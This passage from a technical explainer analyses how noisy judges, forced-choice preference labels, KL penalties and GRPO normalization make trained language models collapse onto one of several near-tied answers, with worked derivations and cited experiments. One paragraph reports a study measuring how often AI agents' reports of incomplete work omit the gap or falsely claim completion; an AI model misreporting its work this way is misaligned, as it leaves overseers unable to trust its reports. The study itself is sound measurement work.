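The team also tested the judges on deciding whether a summary agreed with its source. The three judges averaged 59.1%, 69.8% and 79.4% accuracy on single runs, and 61.4%, 72.3% and 80.6% with a majority vote of the three runs. With sampling turned off, so that each judge always gave the same answer for a given summary, accuracy was 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2%, slightly below the single-run average. Turning off sampling makes verdicts repeatable but not more accurate. In training, a judge without sampling would repeat the same errors instead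 of making random ones that average out.

Averaging repeated verdicts also has limits. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% consistency for a judge repeating its own verdicts and 76% agreement between different judges. Some judges favor whichever response comes first, and a majority vote over repeated trials does not remove this bias. Language-model judges therefore have fixed errors as well as sampling noise.

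The noise can be small when the question is clear. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports of incomplete work eight times each, deciding whether the report admitted the gap, omitted it or claimed that the work was complete. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports. For 43 of the other 69, the verdicts differed on whether the report had omitted the gap or claimed that the work was complete. The noise was concentrated in borderline cases, which suggests that near-ties would be noisier than the overall figure implies.

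### How preference data creates gaps

Noise can also become fixed when a judge's verdicts serve as training labels for a reward model, because a chance verdict can influence the model's scores for as long as the developer uses that model. Human preference labels can fix noise in the same way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators make these judgments under time pressure and possible ambiguity, and that reasonable annotators may disagree.

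In many datasets, annotators must pick a winner even when they have no preference. Suppose that out of 100 people comparing responses A and B, 25 prefer A, 15 prefer B, and 60 see no difference. The Bradley-Terry model converts A's share of the votes, $p$, into a score gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the gap depends on how the 60 are recorded.

| What happens to the 60 undecided votes | Share for A | Gap in favor of A |
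|---|---|---|
| They choose at random | 55% | 0.20 |
| The developer discards them | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| They choose the longer response, which is A | 85% | 1.73 |
| They choose the longer response, which is B | 25% | −1.10 |

Forced choices thus do the most damage when undecided annotators share a habit. If they tended to pick the longer response, for example, the reward model would learn to treat length as a sign of quality. If they choose at random, the score gap only shrinks. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues more generally that when people perceive ties but the data has no tie option, the learned reward model misjudges the strength of their preferences.

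Discarding ties creates a different problem because, like DeepSeek's filter for its helpfulness reward model, it leaves few examples of two good answers that deserve the same score. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes discarding ties as common practice and cites the developers of Llama 3, who dropped pairs of similar responses. They did so for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

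A gap can also come from averaging over people who disagree. If 55% of readers strongly prefer the river and 45% strongly prefer the weaver, the fitted gap is 0.20, the same as in the first row of the table, where most people saw no difference. A single score per response can't distinguish these cases. Chance can also create a gap when only a few people judge each pair. With three votes per pair and no tie option, a majority vote always produces a winner, and if readers are evenly split, all three votes will agree a quarter of the time by chance. These accidents would largely cancel out over many similar pairs, but they may not for an image that appears in only a few.

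## How training chooses between answers with equal or nearly equal scores

A score gap of 0.04 has the same effect on the training objective whether it came from quality, wording or a few chance votes. How the gap affects the policy depends on the objective, which determines the best possible policy, and on the algorithm, which determines how training moves toward that policy. When two answers nearly tie, the algorithm can move the policy toward one answer while the objective favors the other.

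### The best policy when two scores differ

Without a KL penalty, training maximizes the average score. A policy that always writes the river line averages 1.24, and writing the weaver line one time in ten would lower that to 1.236. The best policy therefore writes only the river line, and it would do so even if the two scores differed by only 0.0001. A more accurate reward model would not prevent this. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that even if the scores matched human preferences perfectly, developers would not want a language model to produce only the single best text.

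With a KL penalty, the size of the gap matters. The multiplier $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ from the discussion of tolerances has a short derivation. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective, so the quantity $r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ must have the same value for every response. Setting the values for responses A and B equal gives

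$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}\right).$$

If the reference model writes the river and the weaver equally often, a β of 0.1 multiplies the river's odds by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, which gives the river a 60% share. A β of 0.01 multiplies the odds by $e^{4}$, or about 55, and the share rises to 98%. Slocum and colleagues express the same result in votes, with each answer weighted by the share of judges who prefer it, raised to the power 1/β. At a β of 0.01, a 51% preference becomes a 98% share.

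*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to argue that narrow outputs are often the correct solution to the problem developers set. In its example, a score gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001 make the higher-scoring answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

They also consider the forward KL penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which swaps the two distributions. They note that GRPO may estimate this version, although its developers meant to use the standard one. The best policy under this penalty is $\pi^*(y)=\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda-r(y))$, where Λ is the constant, larger than the highest score, that makes the probabilities add up to one. The table applies both formulas to the river and the weaver, again with equal reference probabilities.

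| β | River's share, standard KL penalty | River's share, forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 89% |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | 99% |

The forward penalty is gentler when β is small, but it doesn't prevent concentration. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under it, the top answer's share is at least $1-\beta(1-p)/\Delta$, where $p$ is the answer's reference probability and Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With a β of 0.01, the river's share is at least 87.5%.

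*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues from the standard formula that the best policy cannot collapse, because it gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could produce. The premise is right, but with a β of 0.001 the weaver's probability would be about 4 in 10¹⁸, so in practice no user would ever see it.

Unequal reference probabilities can give the lower-scoring answer the larger share. If the reference model wrote the weaver line twice as often as the river line, the two would have equal shares when β was 0.04/ln 2, or about 0.058. A larger β would put the weaver ahead, and a smaller one would put the river ahead. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a simulation with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75 and the other 1.0, but the reference model produced the better one much less often. According to the formula, the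 preference should switch at a β of 0.132, and the trained policy's preference did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

The calculation also assumes a fixed reference model. When developers replace the reference with the latest policy, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps, the same score gap shifts the odds again from the new starting point. If training reached the best policy before each replacement, ten rounds with a β of 0.1 would multiply the river's odds by $e^{0.4}$ ten times, raising its share to 98%. A single round with a β of 0.01 would produce the same shift.

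### Exact ties

If two answers have equal scores, the exponential factor is 1, and the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's odds between them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this holds for any β and for both versions of the penalty. If the reference model wrote the river line 15 times as often as the weaver line, the best policy would too, and reducing β would not change that ratio.

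Reward alone doesn't determine how a policy divides probability among equally rewarded answers. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) consider mathematics training, where a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. They prove that every policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum reward, whether it always gives the same one or spreads its probability evenly among them. If training with such rewards narrows the policy to one correct answer, the cause must lie in the training process.

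### Why ordinary updates favor the more common answer

Suppose that a policy chooses among three answers and stores one adjustable number, a logit $z_i$, for each. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $\pi_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Ordinary policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to its effect on the average reward $\bar r=\sum_k\pi_k r_k$. Raising $z_i$ raises $\pi_i$ at the rate $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ and lowers every other $\pi_k$ at the rate $\pi_i\pi_k$, so

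$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i}=\pi_i r_i-\pi_i\sum_k \pi_k r_k=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

Each update changes an answer's logit by the learning rate times the answer's current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the logits change by 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09, 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07 and 0.20 × (−0.8) = −0.16, each times the learning rate. Both good answers become more likely relative to the bad one, but the more common good answer also becomes more likely relative to the other, although their rewards are identical.

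When the update is repeated in small steps, $e^{-z_1}-e^{-z_2}$ and the sum of the three logits stay constant, so the bad answer's remaining share exactly determines the other two shares.

| Bad answer | More common good answer | Less common good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 35% |
| 1% | 66% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 20% |

At a constant learning rate, the share of bad answers takes about eight times as long to fall from 1% to 0.1% as to fall from 20% to 1%. The advantage of a good answer in this example equals the share of bad answers, so the share of the more common good answer approaches 100% more and more slowly. If the policy gave no bad answers at the start, the shares of the two good answers would not change.

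Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) start from the same equation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a positive feedback loop in which an answer that is slightly ahead gets larger updates, which put it further ahead. They say the ratio between the two answers grows exponentially and collapse is inevitable. The ratio does grow, but exponential growth would require the advantages to stay constant, and they shrink as bad answers disappear. Lochab and colleagues derive a similar equation and also treat the advantage as fixed. In a real run, which stops after a limited number of steps, this effect may go no further than an 80:20 split.

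The same mechanism can work against the higher score in a near-tie. Suppose the policy writes the weaver line (1.20) 60% of the time, the river line (1.24) 20% of the time, and the clumsy line (0.40) 20% of the time. The average score is 1.048. The weaver's logit rises by 0.091 and the river's by only 0.038, so the weaver's lead in probability grows despite its lower score. If the clumsy line later disappeared, leaving the weaver at 80% and the river at 20%, the average would be 1.208, above the weaver's score. The river's logit would then rise by 0.0064 and the weaver's would fall by the same amount, so training would favor the river, but far more slowly than it had first favored the weaver.

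This bias toward common answers comes from adjusting logits directly. Natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, and its idealized step is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\eta\, r(y)},$$

where η is the step size. Tied answers get the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. With η at 1, the shares of 45%, 35% and 20% become 52%, 40% and 8%, and the good answers stay at a ratio of 9 to 7. The REBEL algorithm, which Oertell, Zhan and colleagues describe as an approximation of this kind of update, fits the policy so that the change in the log-odds between two responses equals η times their score gap. If the gap is zero, the odds stay where they were.

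Natural policy gradient preserves the odds between two answers only when their scores are exactly equal. A gap of 0.04 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by $e^{0.04\eta}$ at every step, so with η = 1, the river's share rises from 50% to 98% in 100 steps. Each step produces the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/η and the previous policy as the reference.

All these calculations treat each answer as a separate item with its own logit. A language model divides an idea's probability among many wordings, and the same weights affect all of them, so the figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.

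### Chance in small groups

The updates above are averages over everything the policy might write. GRPO estimates them from a small group of samples, whose proportions rarely match the policy's exactly. If a policy wrote only the river and weaver lines, each half the time, 73% of groups of eight would contain more of one line than the other.

When all the scores in a group are equal, imbalance has no effect, because every response matches the group average and has an advantage of zero. It does have an effect when the group includes a worse answer. Suppose a group has four river lines, two weaver lines and two clumsy lines, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so each good line has an advantage of 0.25. The four river lines contribute 1.0 in total and the two weaver lines 0.5, only because the river happened to come up twice as often. The policy that generates the next group then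 leans toward the river. Another run could just as easily lean toward the weaver, so the sampling errors cancel across many runs, but they accumulate within a single run.

Lochab and colleagues simulated this with a policy over 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps from three starting points, with five random seeds for each. When the probabilities of the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, or even 1.5:1.2:1, the most likely one came to dominate in all five runs. When the three started equally likely, every run still collapsed, but the dominant output was the first in three runs, the second in one and the third in one. The collapse was more complete than the slow drift calculated above suggested, perhaps because GRPO also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the updates when few wrong answers remain.

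An answer that falls far behind rarely gets a chance to recover. If the policy writes the weaver line 1% of the time, the line appears at least once in 7.7% of groups of 8, 15% of groups of 16, and 47% of groups of 64. The loss is better described as slow to reverse than as irreversible, the term Lochab and colleagues use, because a rare answer still turns up occasionally and updates to similar texts can raise or lower its probability in the meantime.

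Language models also stop producing some tied answers during training. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of problems with several correct solutions, such as coloring a graph or writing a Python function. A program checks each response and identifies which solution it uses, so the results don't depend on a classifier's judgment of meaning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three algorithms on five kinds of problem. The chance that two correct responses to a problem used different solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way. After training, it did so for as few as 22, with Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that omits the division by the standard deviation.

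### Training on random scores

Random rewards are the extreme case, because the scores carry no information about the answers. Every policy has the same expected reward, so the true policy gradient is zero, and any consistent change in behavior must come from the training algorithm.

In 2025, Oertell and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model on random rewards and tracked its accuracy on the MATH problem set. Accuracy stayed flat with REBEL and with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group and applies no clipping. Accuracy changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, and the direction depended on the seed. For example, GRPO improved the model in one run and made it worse in another. Oertell and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts in PPO and GRPO, such as clipping and normalization, which can make their updates differ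 from the true policy gradient.

They also tested a choice between two options that were equally good on average. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, favored neither option, but GRPO favored the one that the starting policy chose more often. If the rewards were independent of the option, normalization alone could not produce this bias in a single update, because every sample's advantage would average zero. This suggests that the bias came from clipping or from repeated updates on the same samples.

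This bias has a different cause from the one in the three-answer example, where the exact policy gradient favors the common answer provided that a worse answer is present. In the random-reward test, the exact gradient favors neither option, and the preference comes from GRPO's approximations. The flat accuracy curves for RLOO and REBEL don't show that those algorithms kept every method, since a policy could shift from one correct method to another without changing its accuracy on mathematics problems.

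### Three corrections

Sinha and colleagues propose to remove the probability from the update. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward of each answer by the share of the group that gave the same answer. If five responses in a group of eight are river lines and three are weaver lines, and all have a reward of 1, the river lines now count 1/(5/8) = 1.6 and the weaver lines 1/(3/8) ≈ 2.67. The weaver gets a positive advantage because it is rarer. On average, the change to each logit becomes

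$$r_i-\pi_i\sum_k r_k.$$

For shares of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, this gives 0.1, 0.3 and −0.4, so the less common good answer catches up with the more common one. Training settles when each answer's share is proportional to its reward. Here, that means an even split between the two good answers and nothing for the bad one.

That end point suits rewards of 0 and 1 but works badly with reward model scores. Scores of 1.24, 1.20 and 0.40 would give the river 44%, the weaver 42% and the clumsy line 14%. Adding 10 to every score would make the shares 34%, 34% and 32%, even though the predicted preferences would stay the same. The proof also requires non-negative rewards, and reward models often return negative scores. A developer would need to rescale the scores first, and the choice of scale would determine how often the language model still produced bad writing.

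Sinha and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on three reasoning tasks where every valid answer is known and earns a reward of 1. They measured the fraction of valid answers that the trained model could produce.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the observations | 16% | 44% |
| 3D block structures that fit a top view | 32% | 90% |
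| Logical expressions that fit the data | 10% | 61% |

The gains are large, but the comparison has no figure for the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO had removed. The method was also sensitive to its settings. On the causal task, the fraction ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the limit on how far the division could raise a reward. A drug design test comes closer to near-ties because it used graded rewards between 0 and 1. The method found 7,371 distinct molecules with rewards above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established algorithm for this purpose.

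Lochab and colleagues keep the reward as it is and share out the updates differently. Their method, UCPO, adds a penalty when the policy's correct answers are unevenly distributed. In practice, it keeps the total advantage of the correct responses in a group but gives each of the $n$ correct responses the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1-\tau}{n}+\tau\,\frac{1/\pi_i}{\sum_j 1/\pi_j},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of response $i$ and τ, set at 0.2, controls the strength. If four correct responses have relative probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the rare one gets 31% of the total advantage instead of 25%. When every response in the group is correct, the total is zero and the method has no effect.

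Lochab and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 competition problems, with β at zero. On average across five benchmarks, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was correct was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than with GRPO. The accuracy of a single attempt barely changed for the two larger models and fell from 41.8% to 39.7% for the smallest. The largest gain on any one benchmark was 13 points, or four problems out of 30, for one of the 7-billion-parameter models on a 2024 competition. Among correct solutions, the share of mathematical expressions that appeared in no other solution rose from 18% to 22%.

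GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty but change the rewards so that the best policy spreads probability evenly across the good answers. Their method, MARA, sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Each good answer then gets the anchor's reward plus β times the log of the ratio between the anchor's probability and its own under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the river 30% and the weaver 10%, and β is 0.1. The river is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.24, while the weaver gets 1.24 + 0.1 × ln 3 ≈ 1.35, which exactly offsets the river's threefold lead. Small score gaps above the threshold therefore no longer affect the best policy, though someone must still choose the threshold.

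MARA and UCPO both use the probability of an exact text, so a strange wording of the river metaphor is as improbable as a new idea and gets a similar boost. Inverse probability scaling counts answers instead. This works for graphs and molecules, but for metaphors it would require a reliable way to group them by meaning.

### Where the explanations disagree

Slocum and colleagues and GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula, but the former blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, while the latter attribute much of it to a penalty that is too weak. Slocum and colleagues' objection is that one coefficient controls both how spread out the policy is and how closely it follows the reference model, so a developer can't adjust one without the other. Removing the penalty would make the narrowing at a near-tie worse, because the best policy would then always give the higher-scoring answer,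 however small the gap.

Researchers also disagree about whether the policy can reach the best solution at all. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) blames the standard KL divergence for being mode-seeking, meaning that a policy fitted with it tends to settle on one peak of a target that has several. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens only when the policy is too simple to match the target. They show that a single bell curve settles on one of two peaks while a flexible distribution matches both, and they class large pretrained models as flexible. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes instead that a language model can't match the target exactly. A small β then favors whichever reachable policy gives valid answers slightly more often, even if that policy is much narrower. For one-sentence metaphors, GX-Chen and colleagues probably have the better case, because a language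 model can easily divide its probability between two words such as "river" and "weaver". Matching the target is harder for long answers with many interdependent choices.

Sinha et al., Lochab et al., and d'Aliberti et al. attribute the collapse to the training updates. Sinha et al. make the strongest claim, that maximizing average reward inherently causes collapse and a KL penalty only opposes it. But their theorem covers training on reward alone. With a KL penalty, there is a single best policy even when answers tie exactly. That policy keeps the reference model's odds between the tied answers, and exact updates would eventually return to it.

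One of their experiments suggests that real training may not reach that result. They gave the same reward to two destinations on a grid, one with 35 paths leading to it and the other with 7, and added a bonus for varied behavior. A policy that used all 42 paths equally would reach the first destination 83% of the time. By the end of training, GRPO reached it nearly 100% of the time, although it had found both destinations early. A metaphor that a model can phrase in many ways has a similar advantage over one with few natural phrasings.

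Evidence from language models suggests that the updates are a cause of narrowing when scores tie exactly. Neither objective favors one tied answer over another beyond the reference odds, yet d'Aliberti and colleagues measured a fall in variety almost everywhere. For near-ties, the objective alone is enough to cause narrowing, since the best policy gives the river a 98% probability when β is 0.01. In a run that stops early, the model should favor the answer it wrote most often before training if the updates dominate, and the higher-scoring answer if the objective dominates. The language-model experiments of these three teams can't show which dominates, because their checkers gave every correct answer the same reward.

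## Per-prompt normalization and the size of a near-tie

In the updates worked out above, the push toward the river shrinks as its lead over the weaver shrinks. At equal shares, a gap of 0.04 moves the policy one twenty-fifth as far as a gap of 1. Standard GRPO removes this dependence on the size of the gap. It subtracts the group's average score from each reward, then divides the results by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards, a measure of how widely they are spread. This division, called per-prompt normalization, keeps prompts with widely spread scores from dominating an update, but it also discards the size of the gap, which is the only evidence in the scores that two answers nearly tie.

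### The normalized advantage

For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and average $\bar r$, the normalized advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s+\delta},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny positive constant. Some versions divide by $G$ instead of $G-1$ under the square root, which makes every advantage in a group of eight about 7% larger.

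Multiplying every reward by a positive number $c$ also multiplies $s$ and each reward's distance from the average by $c$. The factor cancels, so the advantages stay the same apart from the effect of $\delta$. A reward model whose gaps are a thousand times smaller would therefore train the policy in almost the same way.

The group of five river lines (1.24) and three weaver lines (1.20) has raw advantages of 0.015 and −0.025. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.0207, gives normalized advantages of 0.72 and −1.21. If three clumsy lines (0.40) replace the weaver lines, the raw advantages are about twenty times larger, at 0.315 and −0.525. The standard deviation also rises, to 0.435, so the normalized advantages are again 0.72 and −1.21. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 70 judges in 100 would prefer the river line to the clumsy line and 51 in 100 would prefer it to the weaver line, but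 GRPO favors the river line equally strongly in both cases.

The pattern is clearest when seven responses have the same score and one scores higher by Δ. The average is Δ/8 above the seven, so the best response is 7Δ/8 above the average. The sample standard deviation is Δ/√8. Dividing by it gives normalized scores of 7/√8 ≈ 2.47 for the best response and −1/√8 ≈ −0.35 for each of the others, whether Δ is 0.001 or 10.

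In a group of eight, an advantage can't exceed 2.47, because the same outlier that raises the numerator also raises the standard deviation. Per-prompt normalization therefore gives near-ties advantages of ordinary size, even though those advantages should be tiny.

### The strength of the update

An update adds up, over the group, each response's advantage times the direction in the model's weights that makes the response more likely. Let answer A make up a share $f$ of the group and score Δ higher than answer B, which makes up the rest. The average score is then $f\Delta$ above B's, so A has an advantage of $(1-f)\Delta$ and B has $-f\Delta$. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the directions that make A and B more likely, the average update without the division is

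$$f(1-f)\Delta\,u_A-(1-f)f\Delta\,u_B=\Delta\,f(1-f)\,(u_A-u_B).$$

The standard deviation of the group's rewards, in the version that divides by $G$, is $\Delta\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing by it leaves

$$\sqrt{f(1-f)}\,(u_A-u_B).$$

The direction of the update is the same, but its strength no longer depends on the gap. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* for rewards of 0 and 1, where the strength of the update equals the standard deviation. The table gives the strength for groups of eight.

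| Higher-scoring responses in the group | No division, gap of 0.04 | No division, gap of 1 | With division, any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With an even split, the division doubles the strength for a clear difference (a gap of 1), from 0.25 to 0.5, and multiplies it by fifty for a near-tie (a gap of 0.04), from 0.01 to 0.5.

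These factors affect training speed. At the same learning rate, the river takes about 100 times as long to rise from 50% to 98% without the division as with it. For a gap of 1, it takes about four times as long. This comparison assumes that each answer has its own logit, the groups match the policy's shares exactly, and there is no KL penalty. On a single prompt, the division changes only the speed, so the three-answer example with two tied answers would still reach the same 80:20 split, but sooner.

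With a KL penalty, the division also changes where training ends, because GRPO does not divide the penalty. In the two-answer model, the penalty pulls the policy back with a strength of $\beta f(1-f)$ times the shift in the log-odds. Without the division, the reward pushes with a strength of $\Delta f(1-f)$, so the two balance when the log-odds have shifted by $\Delta/\beta$, as in the formula for the best policy. With the division and groups of eight, the average push is between 1.7 and 2.5 times $f(1-f)$, whatever the gap. Training would therefore settle roughly as if the river had beaten the weaver by about 2 points instead of 0.04. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the river would outnumber the weaver by more than ten million to one, instead of having a 60% share.

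Few real runs would last long enough to reach that point, and a real run estimates its penalty from samples. But the calculation shows that a coefficient chosen to suit the raw scores does little to protect near-ties once the algorithm normalizes those scores.

### The constant in the denominator

When all eight scores are equal, the standard deviation is zero, and $\delta$ prevents a division by zero. Every advantage is then $0/\delta = 0$, so the group has no effect. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set $\delta$ to 0.0001 when training language models to recommend films, books and music.

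At that value, δ barely affects a near-tie, shrinking the advantages in the river and weaver group by 0.5%. It would halve them only if the standard deviation were also 0.0001, which in an evenly split group means a score gap of about 0.0002. Some reward models round their scores too coarsely to produce a gap that small.

A larger constant would act as a soft tolerance. With δ at 0.1, the river and weaver group would keep 17% of its normalized advantages, while the river and clumsy group would keep 81%. However, 0.1 suits only scores on this scale, so a developer would have to choose δ again for every reward model.

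### Why the balance between prompts matters most

The optimizer removes much of this fifty-fold difference in strength. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative, which divides the recent average gradient for each weight by a measure of that gradient's recent size. If every gradient in a run were fifty times larger, Adam would take almost the same steps. In a run made up entirely of near-ties, dropping the per-prompt division would therefore change the pace of training far less than one would expect from the table.

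Adam rescales the gradient only after it has been summed over all the prompts in a batch, so it can't restore the balance between them. For example, a batch of 32 evenly split prompts might contain eight near-ties with a gap of 0.04 and 24 prompts with a gap of 1. Without the division, the near-ties contribute 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 to a total strength of 6.08, or about 1%. With the division, all 32 prompts have a strength of 0.5, and the near-ties contribute 25%.

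These percentages add up the strengths of the training signals and ignore their directions, which can reinforce or cancel one another. They still show the main harm, which is that a quarter of the training signal now comes from prompts whose scores carry almost no information about quality. That quarter competes with the signal from prompts on which the policy had something to learn. The KL penalty goes into the same sum, so its weight relative to the near-ties also falls.

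### When noise reverses the sign

The harm depends on how often the small gaps point the wrong way. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derive the chance of this for a response whose true reward is one standard deviation from its group's average. If errors in the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, then

$$P(\text{correct sign})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\text{variance of the true rewards in the group}}{\text{variance of the errors}}.$$

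Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives one half at zero and approaches one for large positive numbers. The next table applies the formula to groups of eight.

| Spread of true rewards ÷ spread of errors | Chance that the advantage has the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 46% |
| 0.04 | 48% |

The table's last row describes the river and weaver answers in an evenly split group, assuming the 0.04 gap is a real difference and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Each true reward is then 0.02 from the average, and the update raises the probability of the worse answer almost as often as that of the better one. Larger groups do not make the sign of any single response's update more reliable. As $G$ grows, the chance of a correct sign in the top row drops slightly, from 86% to 84%.

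Zheng and colleagues also measured errors of this kind by rewriting each of 60 travel plans, for groups of two to eight people, 55 times without changing its content, for example by discussing the travelers in a different order. Three language-model judges scored every version. For medium- and high-quality plans, the average variance across rewrites was 0.59 with two travelers (a standard deviation of 0.77 points) and 1.10 with eight (1.05 points). In an evenly split group where one plan really is half a point better than the other, errors of that size would give the wrong sign 36% of the time with two travelers and 40% with eight.

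Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so normalization only changes how much these mistakes count. Li and colleagues explain the effect by treating each reward as a true value plus noise. The variance of a group's scores is then roughly the variance of the true values plus the variance of the noise, and the division scales the total to one. When the true values barely differ, almost all of the normalized variance is noise.

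The formula assumes independent errors, so it fits poorly when errors share a bias. If a reward model scores the word "river" too highly, all the lines containing that word in a group can get the wrong sign together.

### Rewards of 0 and 1

Normalization does little harm when a program checks each answer and returns 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The smallest possible gap between two different scores is then 1, and it reflects a real difference in correctness. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the standard deviation (in the version that divides by eight) ranges from 0.33 to 0.50, so the division can change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51. With reward model scores, the corresponding factor for the river and weaver group and the river and clumsy group is 21.

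Within these limits, the division increases the relative weight of prompts that are very hard or very easy for the policy. If groups are large, a problem the policy solves 5% of the time has 44% of the weight of one it solves half the time, compared with 19% without the division. Bay and Yearick estimated that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with known success rates, the division raises the share of the training signal from very hard and very easy problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts with one adjustable parameter each, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, stalled on them.

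Developers may disagree about whether this is a benefit, since some may not want extra weight on the extremes. The evidence from trained language models is mixed but mostly reassuring. Li and colleagues found that the division made little difference to mathematics training with rewards of 0 and 1. In *Many Right Answers*, it helped a 2-billion-parameter recommender and made no clear difference to larger ones.

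### Votes turned into fractions

The recommender experiments also compare whole and fractional rewards on the same task. The training data are requests on Reddit with replies from several people, five on average in the film dataset. For each request, the language model writes eight lists of 20 titles, and GRPO compares the lists one position at a time. With whole rewards, a title earns 1 if anyone who replied named it. With fractional rewards, it earns the share of those people who named it.

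With the share as the reward, a title that one person in 40 suggested earns 0.025, and a title that all 40 suggested earns 1. If only one of the eight lists has such a title at a given position, that list's advantage is 2.47 in either case. More generally, the paper's second proposition states that with $n$ people replying, the division can amplify one person's vote up to $n$ times.

In one run, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on shares diverged, and its KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. This run had no control on list length. When the team added one and trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on shares, it recovered 22.53% of the titles that people had suggested, the same as with rewards of 0 and 1. The authors therefore describe the amplification as a worst case rather than the typical outcome, which seems fair.

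They also tested batch-level scaling, which divides by the standard deviation over all the groups in a batch (here 384 lists) instead of a single group. Every prompt then has the same divisor, so a gap of 0.04 still counts 1/25 as much as a gap of 1. This removes the amplification, but the results were slightly worse.

| Reward for a title | Dividing within each group | Dividing across the batch |
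|---|---|---|
| 1 if anyone named it | 22.53% | 21.84% |
| Share of people who named it | 22.53% | 21.95% |

The figures are the share of suggested titles that the 2-billion-parameter model placed in its list. They give no reason to expect that batch-level scaling improves quality, though the rewards here come from people's actual suggestions and are more trustworthy than a reward model's scores for two metaphors. With batch-level scaling, a few prompts with extreme scores can also shrink the advantages of all the others, and in a batch made up entirely of near-ties, the method would amplify them as much as standard GRPO does.

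### Removing the division from training on open-ended prompts

The most direct test for open-ended writing is the experiment in which GRPO cut the number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user requests, with the 8-billion-parameter Athene reward model as the only measure of quality. They then repeated the run without the division. The win rates below come from GPT-4o's comparisons of the responses with those of a reference model.

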